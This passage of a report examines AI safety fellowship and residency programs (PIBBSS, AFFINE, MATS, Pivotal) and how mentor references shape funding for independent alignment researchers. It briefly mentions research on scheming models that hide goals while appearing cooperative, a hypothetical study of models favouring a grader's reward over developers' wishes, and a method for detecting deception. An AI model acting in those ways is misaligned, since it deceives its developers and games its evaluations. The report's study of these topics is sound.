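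The 2024 fellows were more senior again, and their research was closer to what other alignment researchers were doing. By a rough count, eight of the 12 projects dealt with language models or with how neural networks learn. Matthew Clarke moved from biomedical research to sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method that MATS fellows had helped develop. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics, worked on singular learning theory, the basis of Timaeus's agenda. PIBBSS's retrospective on 2024 presents both as successes. Bringing two experienced scientists into the field may well be worth the cost, but both extended existing agendas. One mentor praised a fellow's output as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", an established area. The organizers planned to balance their research directions better the following year.

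### Longer positions for independent researchers

After the first fellowship, the PIBBSS organizers suggested that people who could already work independently might need six months or more to develop a new direction. PIBBSS took on its first affiliates in January 2024. In a funding proposal later that year, it said it wanted to produce new research leads with novel bets, rather than speed up agendas that already had leaders. An affiliate cost about $50,000 for six months, compared with about $30,000 for a fellow for three. PIBBSS also paired senior theorists with research engineers, because many of the theorists had never run machine learning experiments.

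PIBBSS chose affiliates mainly for their research records, often on personal recommendations. Lucas Teixeira directed its research and had earlier helped run Refine. In a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he wrote that the affiliate program was designed to take fewer risks than the fellowship and followed the staff's research taste more closely. In the fellowship, mentors made the final decisions.

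Ammann, who had stepped down from running PIBBSS that June, said in the same discussion that the first two years' research had been somewhat disappointing. Many theoretical projects had seemed compelling but led to nothing useful, because they were never tested against a real system to see whether they were on the right track. Ammann wanted PIBBSS to take very early ideas and test them until there was enough evidence for other researchers to consider them.

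Kidd feared that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, and thought the field needed a home for "weird ideas". Another commenter, Adam Scholl, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon depended much on quick feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira thought Carnot and Shannon had probably gained something from the industrial technology around them, and said PIBBSS would admit people like them.

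Teixeira and Scholl may not disagree much about the history, since Carnot could learn from steam engines without needing a new result every week. Fast feedback matters more in a six-month position, because an affiliate whose idea takes three years to test would have little to show at the end, even if the idea was good.

### Computational mechanics

The clearest new agenda to come through PIBBSS uses computational mechanics to study neural networks. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, worked on it as a PIBBSS affiliate and co-founded Simplex with Paul Riechers, a physicist.

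Computational mechanics is an established field that studies what information a system needs to keep to predict what comes next. Suppose a source produces the letter A, then B, then either letter at random, and repeats this cycle. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, it can't have come from the B position, and it is twice as likely to have come from the A position as from the random one. The observer should therefore expect B next with a probability of two thirds.

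Each new letter changes the observer's three probabilities, which add up to one and can therefore be plotted as a point in a triangle. In Simplex's 2024 funding proposal, Shai and Riechers predicted that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, would reproduce the arrangement of these points in its internal activity. For some sources the points form a fractal, and Shai and Riechers found this fractal in transformers they had trained on data from such sources.

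Transformers are trained only to predict the next token, and different states of knowledge can lead to the same prediction. Storing only the prediction would lose the difference between those states. Before reading anything, the observer in the example expects A and B with equal probability. After reading A and then B, the observer knows that the next letter is the random one, so it again expects both equally, but it also knows that the letter after that will be A. Simplex found that when data had this property, transformers kept such states separate in their earlier layers and lost the distinction in the final ones.

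Shai and Riechers hoped to check whether interpretability tools give the right answer by using sources they fully understood, and to define abilities such as generalization precisely enough to study them. They acknowledged that the theory applies most naturally to perfect predictors, which AI systems are not, and that they had yet to show it could work on the largest models.

Other researchers took an interest early on. Eight teams worked on the agenda at a 2024 hackathon, and Shai was due to take on fellows at MATS. PIBBSS says it greatly improved the quality and speed of Shai's experiments, but Ammann noted that the ideas were already relatively mature when PIBBSS began supporting them. As with Timaeus, researchers brought well-developed mathematics from another field and needed help connecting it to alignment. MATS also counts Simplex among its alumni's organizations, so adding up each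 program's successes would count Simplex twice.

PIBBSS can claim more of the credit for Gabriel Weil's work on tort law, since Weil did the initial research during its 2023 fellowship. Weil later joined PIBBSS's board.

### An agenda written by the staff

PIBBSS's staff have also produced an agenda. Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and Teixeira searched for neglected ideas that might be useful for AI safety, a project they called horizon scanning, and settled on renormalization. Physicists use this technique to describe a complicated system at a larger scale, keeping only the details that matter there. For example, an engineer can predict how water will flow through a pipe without following individual molecules. In *Opportunity Space*, Greenspan (2025) proposed treating neural networks as complex statistical systems and applying renormalization to them.

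PIBBSS then planned to hire affiliates to work on renormalization, and *Call for Collaboration* invited proposals within a few research programs the team had already identified. This is a sensible way to start an agenda, because physicists who know the technique may never have considered using it on AI. But the staff had chosen the question before the affiliates arrived. An affiliate hired this way is more like a MATS fellow in a new stream than a Refine participant, though with more freedom than the MATS fellow to decide how to proceed.

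### Six weeks to write a proposal

The PIBBSS–Iliad residency ran in London from January 5 to February 13, 2026, and was open to researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. It paid residents $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. In their announcement, PIBBSS and Iliad asked each resident to finish with a detailed research proposal. Iliad would then help residents apply to funders for another 6 to 24 months of support to start a new research group or join an existing project.

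The organizers listed 35 possible topics. They marked 20 as more developed, some with teams that a resident could join, and left the other 15 more open. Residents would have a mentor by default and could work within an existing direction or develop a new one.

This design addresses one of Refine's difficulties, because six weeks is a reasonable time to plan an agenda, though far too short to carry one out. It also gives funders something specific to judge. However, residents may propose whatever they expect funders to like, which could bring back the pressure towards familiar work.

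Neither organization appears to have published the proposals or said how many received funding, so there is no way yet to tell whether the residency led to new agendas. Iliad described the residency as a pilot and replaced it with a month of classes called the Iliad Intensive and a three-month fellowship of mentored research, which it said would give fellows enough time to produce substantial research. The autumn 2026 fellowship ended on December 4, and Iliad scheduled four more Intensives between August and November. These programs may train mathematicians well, but Iliad no longer mentions a proposal for independent research as the intended result in its announcements.

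### AFFINE's month of peer teaching

AFFINE did not ask participants for new research. Mateusz Bagiński, a 2024 PIBBSS fellow, created the program and worked with Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer of Orthogonal, Tamsin Leake's organization. They budgeted $179,520 for the month-long program, or about $6,000 for each of the 30 eventual participants, and a private funder covered it.

The seminar took place in a chateau in the Czech countryside from April 28 to May 28. The organizers listed topics that might matter for aligning a superintelligence. Participants would choose a topic, read about it, discuss it with others and then teach it. They could use an app to find reading material and to volunteer publicly to explain a topic. For example, someone puzzled by Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become misleading once people optimize for it, could find a volunteer and arrange a session.

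The AFFINE organizers objected to giving each participant a mentor because good mentors are scarce. They also thought mentorship discourages the initiative they wanted from people who would later set new directions. They believed that teaching an idea forces the teacher to rethink it, and in *AFFINE: a retrospective* they report that participants gained most of their expertise from one another.

AFFINE still relied heavily on mentors. It lists 19, including Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Richard Ngo and Linda Linsefors, or about two for every three participants. PIBBSS had much the same ratio in 2022. The mentors gave talks, ran workshops and advised people individually, though some took part only briefly. Participants could hear several conflicting views of the alignment problem, and no single mentor decided what they worked on. For future seminars, the organizers want to give each participant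 a regular mentor for open-ended guidance, so they seem to object mainly to one mentor having too much influence.

### Participants who expected a test

The organizers told participants that nobody would judge them on what they produced or how many concepts they learned. Participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. According to one participant's comment on the retrospective, the organizers held a mandatory session halfway through and told everyone to stop focusing so much on legible output. The organizers found that it worked better to say directly that they wanted ambitious theoretical thinking, and that participants shouldn't choose anything they could make significant progress on within a month.

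Participants had some grounds for suspicion. AFFINE had said in its call for applicants, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, that it would invite about ten participants to stay for a year if it could raise the money, and would choose them partly for how well they collaborated. So those who wanted to stay knew that someone would assess them, even if not on their research. They also had a reason to be visibly helpful, and a public list of who could teach what was a good place to do that.

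Before the seminar began, Johannes Mayer raised a different concern in a comment on AFFINE's funding proposal. He thought the plan didn't describe the skills people need when there is no obvious next step. He wrote that he had tried to teach people alignment research but couldn't get them to attempt the hardest parts. They either found an easier question that didn't matter much or studied something like linear algebra, where they at least knew what to do next.

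Bagiński replied that learning existing ideas would help participants see which approaches fail and why. The organizers would also try to teach the skills Mayer had in mind, though they didn't expect most people to learn them. Mayer later joined the seminar as a mentor. Refusing to judge output may stop people from choosing an easy research question, but it gives them no reason to stop studying and try a hard one. The organizers now want to introduce the hardest problems at the start, hold more workshops on research skills, and schedule fewer activities.

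Several AFFINE participants worked or wanted to work in governance or public communication. The organizers at first considered this a flaw in a theory seminar, but these participants later said AFFINE had been much more useful to them than governance events. The organizers now plan to recruit more people like them. If such participants continue to benefit, AFFINE could do a lot of good even without producing any new research agendas.

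### What the ratings show

Participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. A month afterwards, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. AFFINE's retrospective doesn't report how many of the 30 answered.

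These are good signs that people enjoyed the month, found it useful and made lasting contacts. They aren't yet evidence of new agendas, because participants can understand the problem better, as they report, and still have no idea what to do about it. Refine's participants recommended it just as warmly without producing the agendas Shimi wanted, and MATS fellows, most of them working on a mentor's agenda, gave their program 9.2. Since participants in such different programs give nearly the same answer, we can't use this question to judge which programs lead to original research.

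The organizers most wanted participants to think freely without worrying about results, and they agree that they can't measure this. They believe they achieved it by the end, and mention how many whiteboards people filled instead of reading or writing papers. The whiteboards are some evidence of how participants spent their time, but people could equally well have filled them with explanations of somebody else's theory.

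A second seminar is scheduled for January 2027. A month after the first seminar, the organizers wrote in a funding request that they still hoped to set up a longer fellowship and were discussing a collaboration with PIBBSS. The year-long program for ten people had apparently not started.

### More time, but less choice

The Moonshot Alignment Program tried a faster approach in August 2025. Kumar (2025), in *Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks*, invited people to look for alignment methods that would still work on superintelligent systems. Small teams would choose a research direction the organizers had vetted, then run experiments to see whether their approach generalized. Like AFFINE, the program was concerned with the hardest part of the problem, and both advertised Demski and Cole Wyeth as mentors. But Moonshot asked for experimental results within five weeks, and AFFINE's organizers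 blame deadlines like this for pushing people towards easier questions.

The other organizers all concluded that new agendas need more time than a short program allows. PIBBSS created affiliate positions, the residency was meant to lead to up to two years of funding, and AFFINE planned a year-long fellowship. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has since offered two-year postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute, a mathematics center in Toronto. These postdoctoral positions come closest to the 12 to 24 months Kidd thought a Connector needed.

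However, the longer positions have tended to offer less choice of subject. The postdoctoral positions are for research on the mathematical foundations of interpretability, and some of the affiliate positions were for renormalization. AFFINE left participants much freer to explore, but only for a month. An organization paying someone for two years understandably wants to know what that person will work on. So far, few people in these programs seem to have had both the time to develop a new agenda and the freedom to choose any subject.

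The programs also differ in whom they recruit. PIBBSS has increasingly chosen people with long research records in other fields, while AFFINE was especially interested in people who had never studied alignment in depth. PIBBSS has better evidence for its approach, since Shai had more than a decade of experience in neuroscience and Weil was already a law professor. But two examples are limited evidence, and AFFINE's participants have had only about six months since the seminar to produce results.

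It could take years to find out whether any of them start an agenda, and the programs may not have secure funding for that long. Gavin Leech, a former volunteer on PIBBSS's admissions team, wrote that as far as Leech knew, PIBBSS usually had less than a year's funding, even though its strategy depends on a few large successes in the long run.

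## Which design features give fellows ownership of their research problem?

Fellows need more than extra time to own a research problem, as PIBBSS's longer positions show. They also need to be able to change the question when they learn something new, and to take the work with them when the program ends. Several other design features could help, and most would fit a mentor-led fellowship as easily as a program for new agendas.

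### Choosing a project or proposing one

Fellows have the most control over their research question when they propose it themselves. A fellow who picks from a mentor's list can avoid the ideas that seem weakest, but the mentor has already decided which questions are worth asking.

MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists streams that differ in how much say fellows have over their projects. Two mentors who study scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, set the direction of every project. In a stream on physical defenses against engineered pathogens, fellows choose from a short list. Another biosecurity mentor lets fellows explore several projects in the first week and welcomes ideas the mentor hasn't thought of, but must agree that the final choice is useful and workable.

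GovAI, which researches AI governance, goes further by letting fellows choose their own topic, and each works with a supervisor, according to its *Winter Fellowship 2026*. Its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* reports that some fellows moved into entirely new areas while others extended their earlier work. So fellows who are free to choose a topic don't always choose a new one, although extending their own work is different from extending a mentor's.

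The best evidence on this feature comes from life science labs in Japan. Shibayama (2019) studied 162 professors and 791 of their PhD students, and found that autonomy lowered students' performance in the short run but improved it in the long run. Professors bear the short-term loss, which gives them a reason to keep control. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama (2020), in *Early career training and development of academic independence*, found that scientists who had more autonomy early in their careers in the "upstream" parts of research, such as deciding what to study, tended to become more independent later.

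Professors may give more freedom to students who already seem independent, so autonomy may not have caused all of the difference. Autonomy in a fellowship could also bring most of the short-term drawbacks and much less of the long-term benefit, because a fellow has weeks to recover from a bad choice, while a PhD student has years.

Some fellows find they have more freedom than they can use. After the winter 2023–24 MATS program, one fellow said a mentor's light involvement was great for intellectual freedom, but more involvement in the project could have been useful. Another, whose mentor left the research direction open, felt mostly alone.

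### A written plan that outsiders grade

That same winter, ten MATS alumni graded the fellows' research plans. A plan could earn up to 20 points for its account of how AI could cause harm, 40 for its explanation of how the research would help, and 40 for the planned work. The median plan scored 76 out of 100. MATS occasionally used the grades when deciding who could join the extension phase.

A grader from outside the stream can question assumptions that the fellow and mentor share. A good grade might also help a fellow whose mentor is lukewarm about their idea. But none of the three categories covered the choice of question, so a fellow could score well on a question the mentor had chosen. The plan was also due about five weeks into a ten-week program. A fellow who learned then that the question was poor had little time to start on another.

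More practically, many fellows reused parts of their plans in grant applications. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 69% of fellows felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal when they arrived, and that 82% felt confident or very confident by the end. MATS had also run workshops on the subject, so the plans probably don't account for all of this change. Still, a fellow who can explain a project to a funder has some chance of continuing it without joining the mentor's organization.

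### A research manager who isn't the mentor

MATS tried out research management in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez's fellows. A staff member met each fellow weekly to ask about their progress, main obstacles and any feedback for Perez, then summarized the answers in a report. Perez found that these summaries provided almost all the value of his individual check-ins. MATS then offered research managers to most of the next cohort.

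Fellows can tell a research manager about doubts they would hesitate to share with a mentor who evaluates them. One fellow that winter said the manager "gave me a space to question what I was working on". Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would probably or certainly have given them better support than the manager. The median fellow estimated that research management had increased what they accomplished by 10%, but fellows can accomplish more on a mentor's question without owning it.

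The arrangement can fail if fellows think that whatever they say will reach the mentor. In *About my Job*, a research manager who worked for MATS in London in 2025 writes that managers can summarize meetings for mentors but should leave out anything sensitive. The manager also tried to challenge fellows' plans and found this harder than supporting them. The manager warns that too much support and too little criticism early in a project can lead a fellow to run uninformative experiments.

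Research managers may also lack the knowledge to judge a project, and 40% of the mentors who worked with one in winter 2023–24 suggested that managers have more research experience. The London manager thought that deep technical knowledge often wasn't necessary, because a manager can still ask about priorities and uncertainties. Those questions seem enough to make a fellow notice a weak reason for a project, but helping the fellow find a better research question probably takes someone who knows the field.

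### An extension phase with less mentor contact

The spring 2024 extension ran from April 1 to July 25 with 36 fellows. MATS surveyed 16 of them near the end and followed up with 18 about five months later. Around 75% had published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS also reports that 57% had peer-reviewed papers, but describes this in one place as a share of those who published and in another as a share of the whole cohort. If the first description is right, about 43% of the cohort had a peer-reviewed paper.

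Of the 18 fellows who responded to the follow-up, six (33%) were doing independent research, four (22%) were pursuing a PhD and three (17%) had not found employment. One fellow had co-founded Decode Research, an AI safety organization. Fellows who were doing well may have been more likely to answer.

The six independent researchers had more control over their work than most employees do, but some may have wanted a job. About 43% of fellows surveyed near the end of the program named an existing safety organization as their first choice, and several people later continued independent research while looking for a permanent position. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so. Most fellows considering independent research worried about its stability.

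The extension also gave fellows more control over how they worked than over what they worked on. Almost all had joined to continue research from the main program, and most liked moving from exploring ideas to carrying out a project. One fellow, Sara Price, valued the extra time to explore independently, though, and to collaborate with people in other streams. Fellows were evenly split between falling short of their output goals, meeting them and exceeding them.

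Research management was more helpful than in the main program, largely because mentors were less involved and fellows had to be more independent. Former fellows advised later ones to plan for a mentor's absence and to discuss in advance how much support to expect. Some had felt isolated or missed the energy of working alongside the rest of the cohort. A fellow whose mentor has mostly stopped responding controls the project, but may have nobody to point out when it no longer makes sense.

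MATS now accepts roughly 80% of applicants to its longer extension. According to MATS's job advertisement *Extension Program Manager* (2026), recent extensions have had 70 to 80 fellows, who typically finish with at least one publication at a major machine learning conference. That publication standard gives fellows a reason to spend the extra months on their first project instead of starting a second.

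### Credit and the right to continue

Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, tells applicants that fellows "retain ownership of their research". Each fellow works with an outside mentor and a separate research manager. Pivotal offers strong projects an extension of up to six months, with funding, mentorship and office space. It accepted about 90% of extension applications in one recent cohort.

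A right to continue the research is much more useful if the fellow also gets the money, computing power or data the work may need. For example, one MATS stream builds cybersecurity benchmarks from real incidents, using data that the mentors' company doesn't make public. A fellow could be first author of the resulting paper and still be unable to do the next study without the company.

Some fellows continue by joining their mentor's employer. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there full-time on AI safety. They may be able to continue their projects with far more computing power than they could buy themselves, but the company can change its priorities. None of these programs has shown that first authorship or the right to continue a project makes fellows more likely to develop their own agendas. Both plausibly help, because a researcher known for one idea will find it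 easier to get funding for the next.

### Program length and required output

A longer program gives fellows time to abandon a bad question and start again, but it can also keep them on a mentor's topic for longer. The University of Tokyo's *A research paper from Prof. Sotaro Shibayama's group* summarizes a study that surveyed 270 mid-career life scientists and tracked their publications for 15 years after their PhDs. Those who had spent a moderate amount of their early training on their first topic later produced more novel research than those who had spent very little or a lot of time on it.

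These scientists were choosing how to spend years of doctoral and postdoctoral training, so the study doesn't show how many weeks a fellowship should last. But it suggests that learning one topic well can help a person do original work later. A MATS fellow who spends ten weeks, or even 15 months, on a mentor's question is probably at less risk of staying with it too long than a fellow who then takes a job working on the same question for five years.

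What a program expects fellows to produce also affects which questions they can pursue. One example is the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, which OpenAI (2026) says is meant to support independent research by people outside the company. Fellows have OpenAI mentors, a stipend and computing support, and can work remotely or from an office in Berkeley.

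OpenAI has set priority areas, including safety evaluation, robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and severe forms of misuse. The list is broad, and OpenAI says it is not complete. The announcement leaves open whether mentors or fellows propose the projects. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial by the end of the fellowship, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. It prefers empirically grounded work, but fellows get no access to its internal systems.

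Fellows are therefore independent in that they remain outside researchers, which may make it easier for them to publish criticism or take their work elsewhere. They have less independence in choosing a question. A benchmark needs a definition of what it measures, so a fellow who spends most of the program working out that the usual definition is confused will have trouble finishing the benchmark. Studying how OpenAI trains its unreleased models requires internal access. There are no results yet.

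AFFINE's seminar removed the requirement for output, though participants needed some convincing. A program can do this and still assess fellows, for example by asking them to explain what they now believe about a problem and why. Shibayama's findings suggest one reason to remove the requirement. If autonomy first lowers performance and only later raises it, a program that judges fellows by what they publish within a few months will measure only the initial drop. But no program has compared fellows who had to produce something with similar fellows who didn't.

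### Tracks for founders

MATS added a Founding and Field-Building track in autumn 2026 for people who want to start new AI safety organizations or projects. Founders, program directors and chief executives mentor the fellows. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* explains that there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them. The track therefore responds more to a shortage of people who can build organizations than to a shortage of new research questions.

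Its streams offer very different amounts of freedom. A mentor from BlueDot gives fellows one or two weeks to choose what to work on, with regular feedback, and expects them to spend the rest of the program on it. Halcyon, which invests in safety organizations and makes grants, gives "full freedom" to fellows who are developing a product or an organization, but wants its more general fellows to go through thousands of people in its database and match them with the companies it supports. At Eleos, which works on the welfare of AI systems, fellow and mentor jointly choose a project that fits the organization's priorities.

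Founders can decide what their organization works on, which may give them more lasting control over a research problem than any fellowship could. But they also have to raise money and manage people, so they may have little time for research. Someone could also use the track to build a good organization around an existing agenda.

The first MATS cohort with this track has just finished, so it is too early to know what its fellows will build. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists the track again for winter 2027.

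### The MATS Residency

When Kidd was raising money for MATS's 2026 programs, he said MATS wanted to launch a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. MATS accepted applications for the residency from August 25 to October 31, 2026. It plans to make final offers in late December and start the first residents in early 2027. It will take up to 30 residents a year, for 6 to 24 months each.

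The Residency has many of the features that could give researchers ownership. Applicants propose their own research, and MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes outside advisers as "a resource, not a line of oversight." Residents earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year and can use as much computing power as their research needs, with no preset limit. The lowest salary is more than two and a half times the $5,000 a month fellows received in autumn 2026, which should ease some of the worries about stability fellows had in 2024.

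Residents join one of three tracks. Bridge is mainly for experienced people moving into AI safety, and Anchor is a staff research position lasting one to two years. Incubation is for people founding a new agenda or organization, and MATS says it doesn't suit anyone who wants to extend an existing agenda. Incubation is the closest thing MATS offers to a program for originating agendas.

MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* lists developmental interpretability among the agendas MATS has incubated. That agenda was mostly Daniel Murfet's plan, so MATS seems willing to count an agenda as its own if it helped develop an idea that began elsewhere.

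MATS has also tried to reduce the pressure to publish. In the Anchor track, it expects residents to share their ideas but doesn't want "some arbitrary cadence of writing" to interrupt them. Incubation applicants must submit a plan for their first 90 days that includes what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop the project, according to MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*. This could make it easier for residents to drop a bad question, because they and MATS will have agreed in advance that stopping is a reasonable result.

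The design could still weaken residents' ownership of their research. MATS reviews each resident's progress about every 12 weeks and uses the reviews to decide what support the next stage needs, so residents may treat advisers' opinions as more binding than MATS intends. MATS also lists the research areas that excite it most, including the safe automation of alignment research and the safety of AI agents. It says these don't limit what people can propose, but applicants competing for 30 places a year have a reason to stay close to them.

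The Residency also isn't for most newcomers. MATS doesn't require a PhD or formal publications, but it expects a substantial body of work and two references. Someone with a promising idea but no track record would first have to build one, quite possibly in a mentor-led fellowship.

### How strong is the evidence?

In the table below, "some evidence" means someone has measured the effect or something close to it, though never in an experiment. "Plausible only" means the argument makes sense but nobody has tested it.

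| Feature | Programs with it | Possible effect on ownership | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow proposes the problem | Refine, GovAI, MATS Residency, some MATS streams | More independence later | Some evidence, from PhD students |
| Outsiders grade a research plan | MATS, winter 2023–24 | Fellow has to justify the question | Plausible only |
| Separate research manager | MATS, Pivotal | Fellow can voice doubts safely | Some evidence, from fellows' own reports |
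| Extension with less mentor contact | MATS, Pivotal | More control over how to do the work | Some evidence, from small surveys |
| | | More freedom to change the question | Plausible only |
| Authorship and the right to continue | Pivotal, Anthropic (authorship) | Fellow can build on the work afterwards | Plausible only |
| Longer program | MATS Residency | Time to replace a bad question | Plausible only |
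| No required output | AFFINE | Freedom to try harder questions | Plausible only |
| Founder track | MATS | Lasting control over an organization's direction | Plausible only |

### Who can change the question in week three?

Suppose a fellow wants to know whether language models prioritize satisfying the system that grades them over doing what their developers want. The fellow gives a model tasks in which the two conflict. By the third week, the model often does what the grader rewards, but its written reasoning suggests that it has misidentified which instructions came from the developers. The fellow now thinks it would be more useful to study how models identify the source of their instructions.

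In the MATS stream on scheming, the fellow could redesign the experiment, but the mentors would decide whether the new question still fit the direction they had set. A model that is merely confused isn't scheming, so the mentors could reasonably say no. The fellow would then have to save the idea for later or try to change streams.

In the Anthropic stream at MATS, a fellow can easily switch projects in the first week. By the third week, a fellow who wants to pursue a new question needs to persuade the researcher who pitched the project. That researcher may like the new question, especially if it came from the project's results.

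If the fellow had enough experience to get into the Residency's Incubation track, they could change the question that day. The 90-day plan might even have listed this result as a reason to do so. Advisers could object, but the first regular review would be about nine weeks away, and by then the fellow would have some results on the new question.

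## How does a mentor's endorsement affect who is funded to work independently?

A fellow who wants to keep working on a new question after a program ends needs funding. Those who don't join an organization usually apply for a grant that covers their living costs for some months. The Long-Term Future Fund was an important source of such grants for years. Its *May 2021* (2021) report lists $60,000 for Adam Shimi to do a year of independent alignment research, the year before he set up Refine.

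A grantmaker has to judge whether an applicant can do research without supervision and whether the idea is worth trying. Both are hard to judge from a few pages by a stranger, especially if the idea is so new that nobody has agreed what progress on it would look like. In a short phone call, a mentor who has met the applicant every week for ten weeks can tell the grantmaker a lot about whether the applicant can work unsupervised.

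A funder needs to know how freely a mentor gives praise to judge how much a recommendation should count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five unknown applicants would do good independent research. If a mentor strongly recommends 60% of the fellows who would do well and 15% of those who wouldn't, half of the people they recommend would do well, so a recommendation raises the funder's estimate from 20% to 50%. If the mentor instead recommends 95% of the fellows who would do well and 90% of the others, a recommendation raises the estimate only to 21%.

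Grantmakers have also had little time to assess applicants themselves. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that it received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. She says its managers generally worked on it for three to ten hours a week, and by default only one of them looked closely at each application. If six managers had each worked five hours a week in the year to March 2023, they would have had less than two hours per application, and some of that time would have gone to their other duties.

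A secondhand opinion saves a grantmaker time only if she knows how far to trust its source. When less experienced evaluators summarized an application for Bergal, she couldn't tell how reliable the summary was and felt she had to read the whole application anyway. A well-known mentor's opinion saves more time because the grantmaker has often seen the mentor's earlier judgments, or at least their research.

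### What references did in actual grants

The fund's public reports describe how references affected several grants. The clearest example is a grant of $167,480 to four people who had started a project at MATS, described in *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They wanted to extend the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, which looks for a pattern in a language model's internal activity that shows whether a statement is true. The method uses the constraint that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one. The team proposed finding further constraints by considering two statements at once.

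Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, was lukewarm about the idea. He thought it might make it slightly easier to monitor AI systems for deception but would not lead to a full solution, and he called the team's proposed extensions reasonable but not amazing. The four had published several papers, but none had an established research record. Strong references from Burns, the lead author of the original paper, and from John Wentworth nevertheless made Larsen "a lot more excited about the project." Larsen had been Wentworth's MATS fellow in 2022, so he presumably knew how to interpret Wentworth's praise.

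References mattered less for Joseph Bloom, who received $50,000 to study how decision transformers, a type of neural network, work internally. Larsen could read Bloom's first results and liked them. A reference added that Bloom was highly motivated and had been among the top three participants in ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers. Bloom went on to release a widely used interpretability library and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

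Vanessa Kosoy's grant depended on other people's opinions of the research itself. The fund gave Kosoy $100,000 for half of a two-year stipend to work on a mathematical agenda on learning and alignment, and MIRI paid the other half. Oliver Habryka, the evaluator, had engaged little with the agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied on several positive references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. He warned that because he was deferring so much to others, he didn't particularly trust his own predictions about the work.

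An applicant with a long enough record may not need a reference. Habryka also approved $220,000 for Alex Turner, although he disagreed quite strongly with most of Turner's research directions. He thought Turner's work within those directions was good, and he especially wanted to reward research that had shown him to be partly wrong. For a newcomer without several years of work like Turner's, a mentor's reference is probably the closest substitute.

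These reports cover only grants that the fund made, and their authors chose which ones to describe at length. The reports don't show how many people with similar ideas the fund turned down because nobody it trusted knew them. A former fund manager who commented on Bergal's post thought this was a serious problem. The managers relied heavily on their personal networks and on other people's impressions, so they were much more likely to fund applicants they already knew of. New theories of how to reduce risk were at a further disadvantage because they took longer to evaluate.

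### Mentors with their own budgets

Mentors who have a budget from Manifund's regranting program can fund a mentee directly instead of writing a reference. The program gives experts between $50,000 and $400,000 to donate as they see fit (Richardson, 2025, *What makes a good "regrant"?*). In the best-known example, Jesse Hoogland's mentor, Evan Hubinger, was the main funder of the first grant to the team that became Timaeus. Richardson, who works for Manifund, calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting, because donors who trust Hubinger's judgment can benefit from what he knows privately about people like Hoogland.

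Neel Nanda has also given money this way. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* praises him for using the connections he makes with early-career researchers through mentoring to find grants to make. His Manifund profile lists $19,200 for a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", which seems to come from his own stream, and two smaller grants for interpretability research. It also lists $10,000 for Transluce, an established organization, so he doesn't fund only his fellows.

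A public grant can influence other funders too. Hoogland told Richardson that others could easily see who was backing Timaeus and why, and was "pretty sure" this had played a significant role in winning later grants. Manifund (2025) likewise says that early public comments by Hubinger and Ryan Kidd likely helped. One of the later grants was $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got anyway.

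If so, later funding is a poor test of whether the first endorsement was right. Manifund argues that its early stake in Timaeus would now be worth $7.6 million if grants were treated as investments and the $160 million for Resolution were used as the latest valuation. That would be more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting. But some later funders may have been following Hubinger, or others who had followed him. Their grants show that his opinion carried weight, but are only partial evidence that the research deserved funding.

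### Getting into the extension phase

MATS chose fellows for its spring 2024 extension based on mentors' endorsements, research-plan grades, and whether the fellows had found outside funding, typically from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) lists several four-month grants for the extension, including $23,159 for Aidan Ewart, $34,100 for Arjun Panickssery and $62,150 for Yoav Tzfati.

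MATS valued outside funding because it meant someone else had evaluated the fellow's research. But funders could ask the mentor for a reference, in which case MATS would be counting the mentor's opinion twice. A mentor's doubts could therefore hurt a fellow's chances with both the funder and MATS.

Most fellows probably had no such trouble. At the end of the main program, mentors rated fellows an average of 8.1 out of 10 on whether they should receive support to continue, where 10 meant the mentor very strongly believed they should. Most applicants for the extension got in. An endorsement that most fellows can get doesn't help a funder choose among those who have one, but lacking one may count heavily against a fellow.

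### What employers want from a reference

Employers rely on endorsements at least as much. In its late-2025 interviews, MATS found that the dominant hiring signal was a candidate's having worked directly with someone whose judgment the employer trusted to be calibrated. Interviewees considered this much more informative than credentials, job interviews or even publications.

A mentor's endorsement also matters to independent researchers, since many of them would like a job later. Someone who spends a year alone on an unusual idea might produce good papers but have no recent colleague to vouch for them. A fellow who expects to need a reference has a reason to stay close to the mentor even when a funder would pay for something else.

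Some of the organizations suggested that mentors write a standardized evaluation of every fellow at the end of the program, covering research taste, speed of execution, communication and independence, among other things. The interviewees found ordinary academic references nearly useless because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". They gave much more weight to evaluations from alignment researchers they knew.

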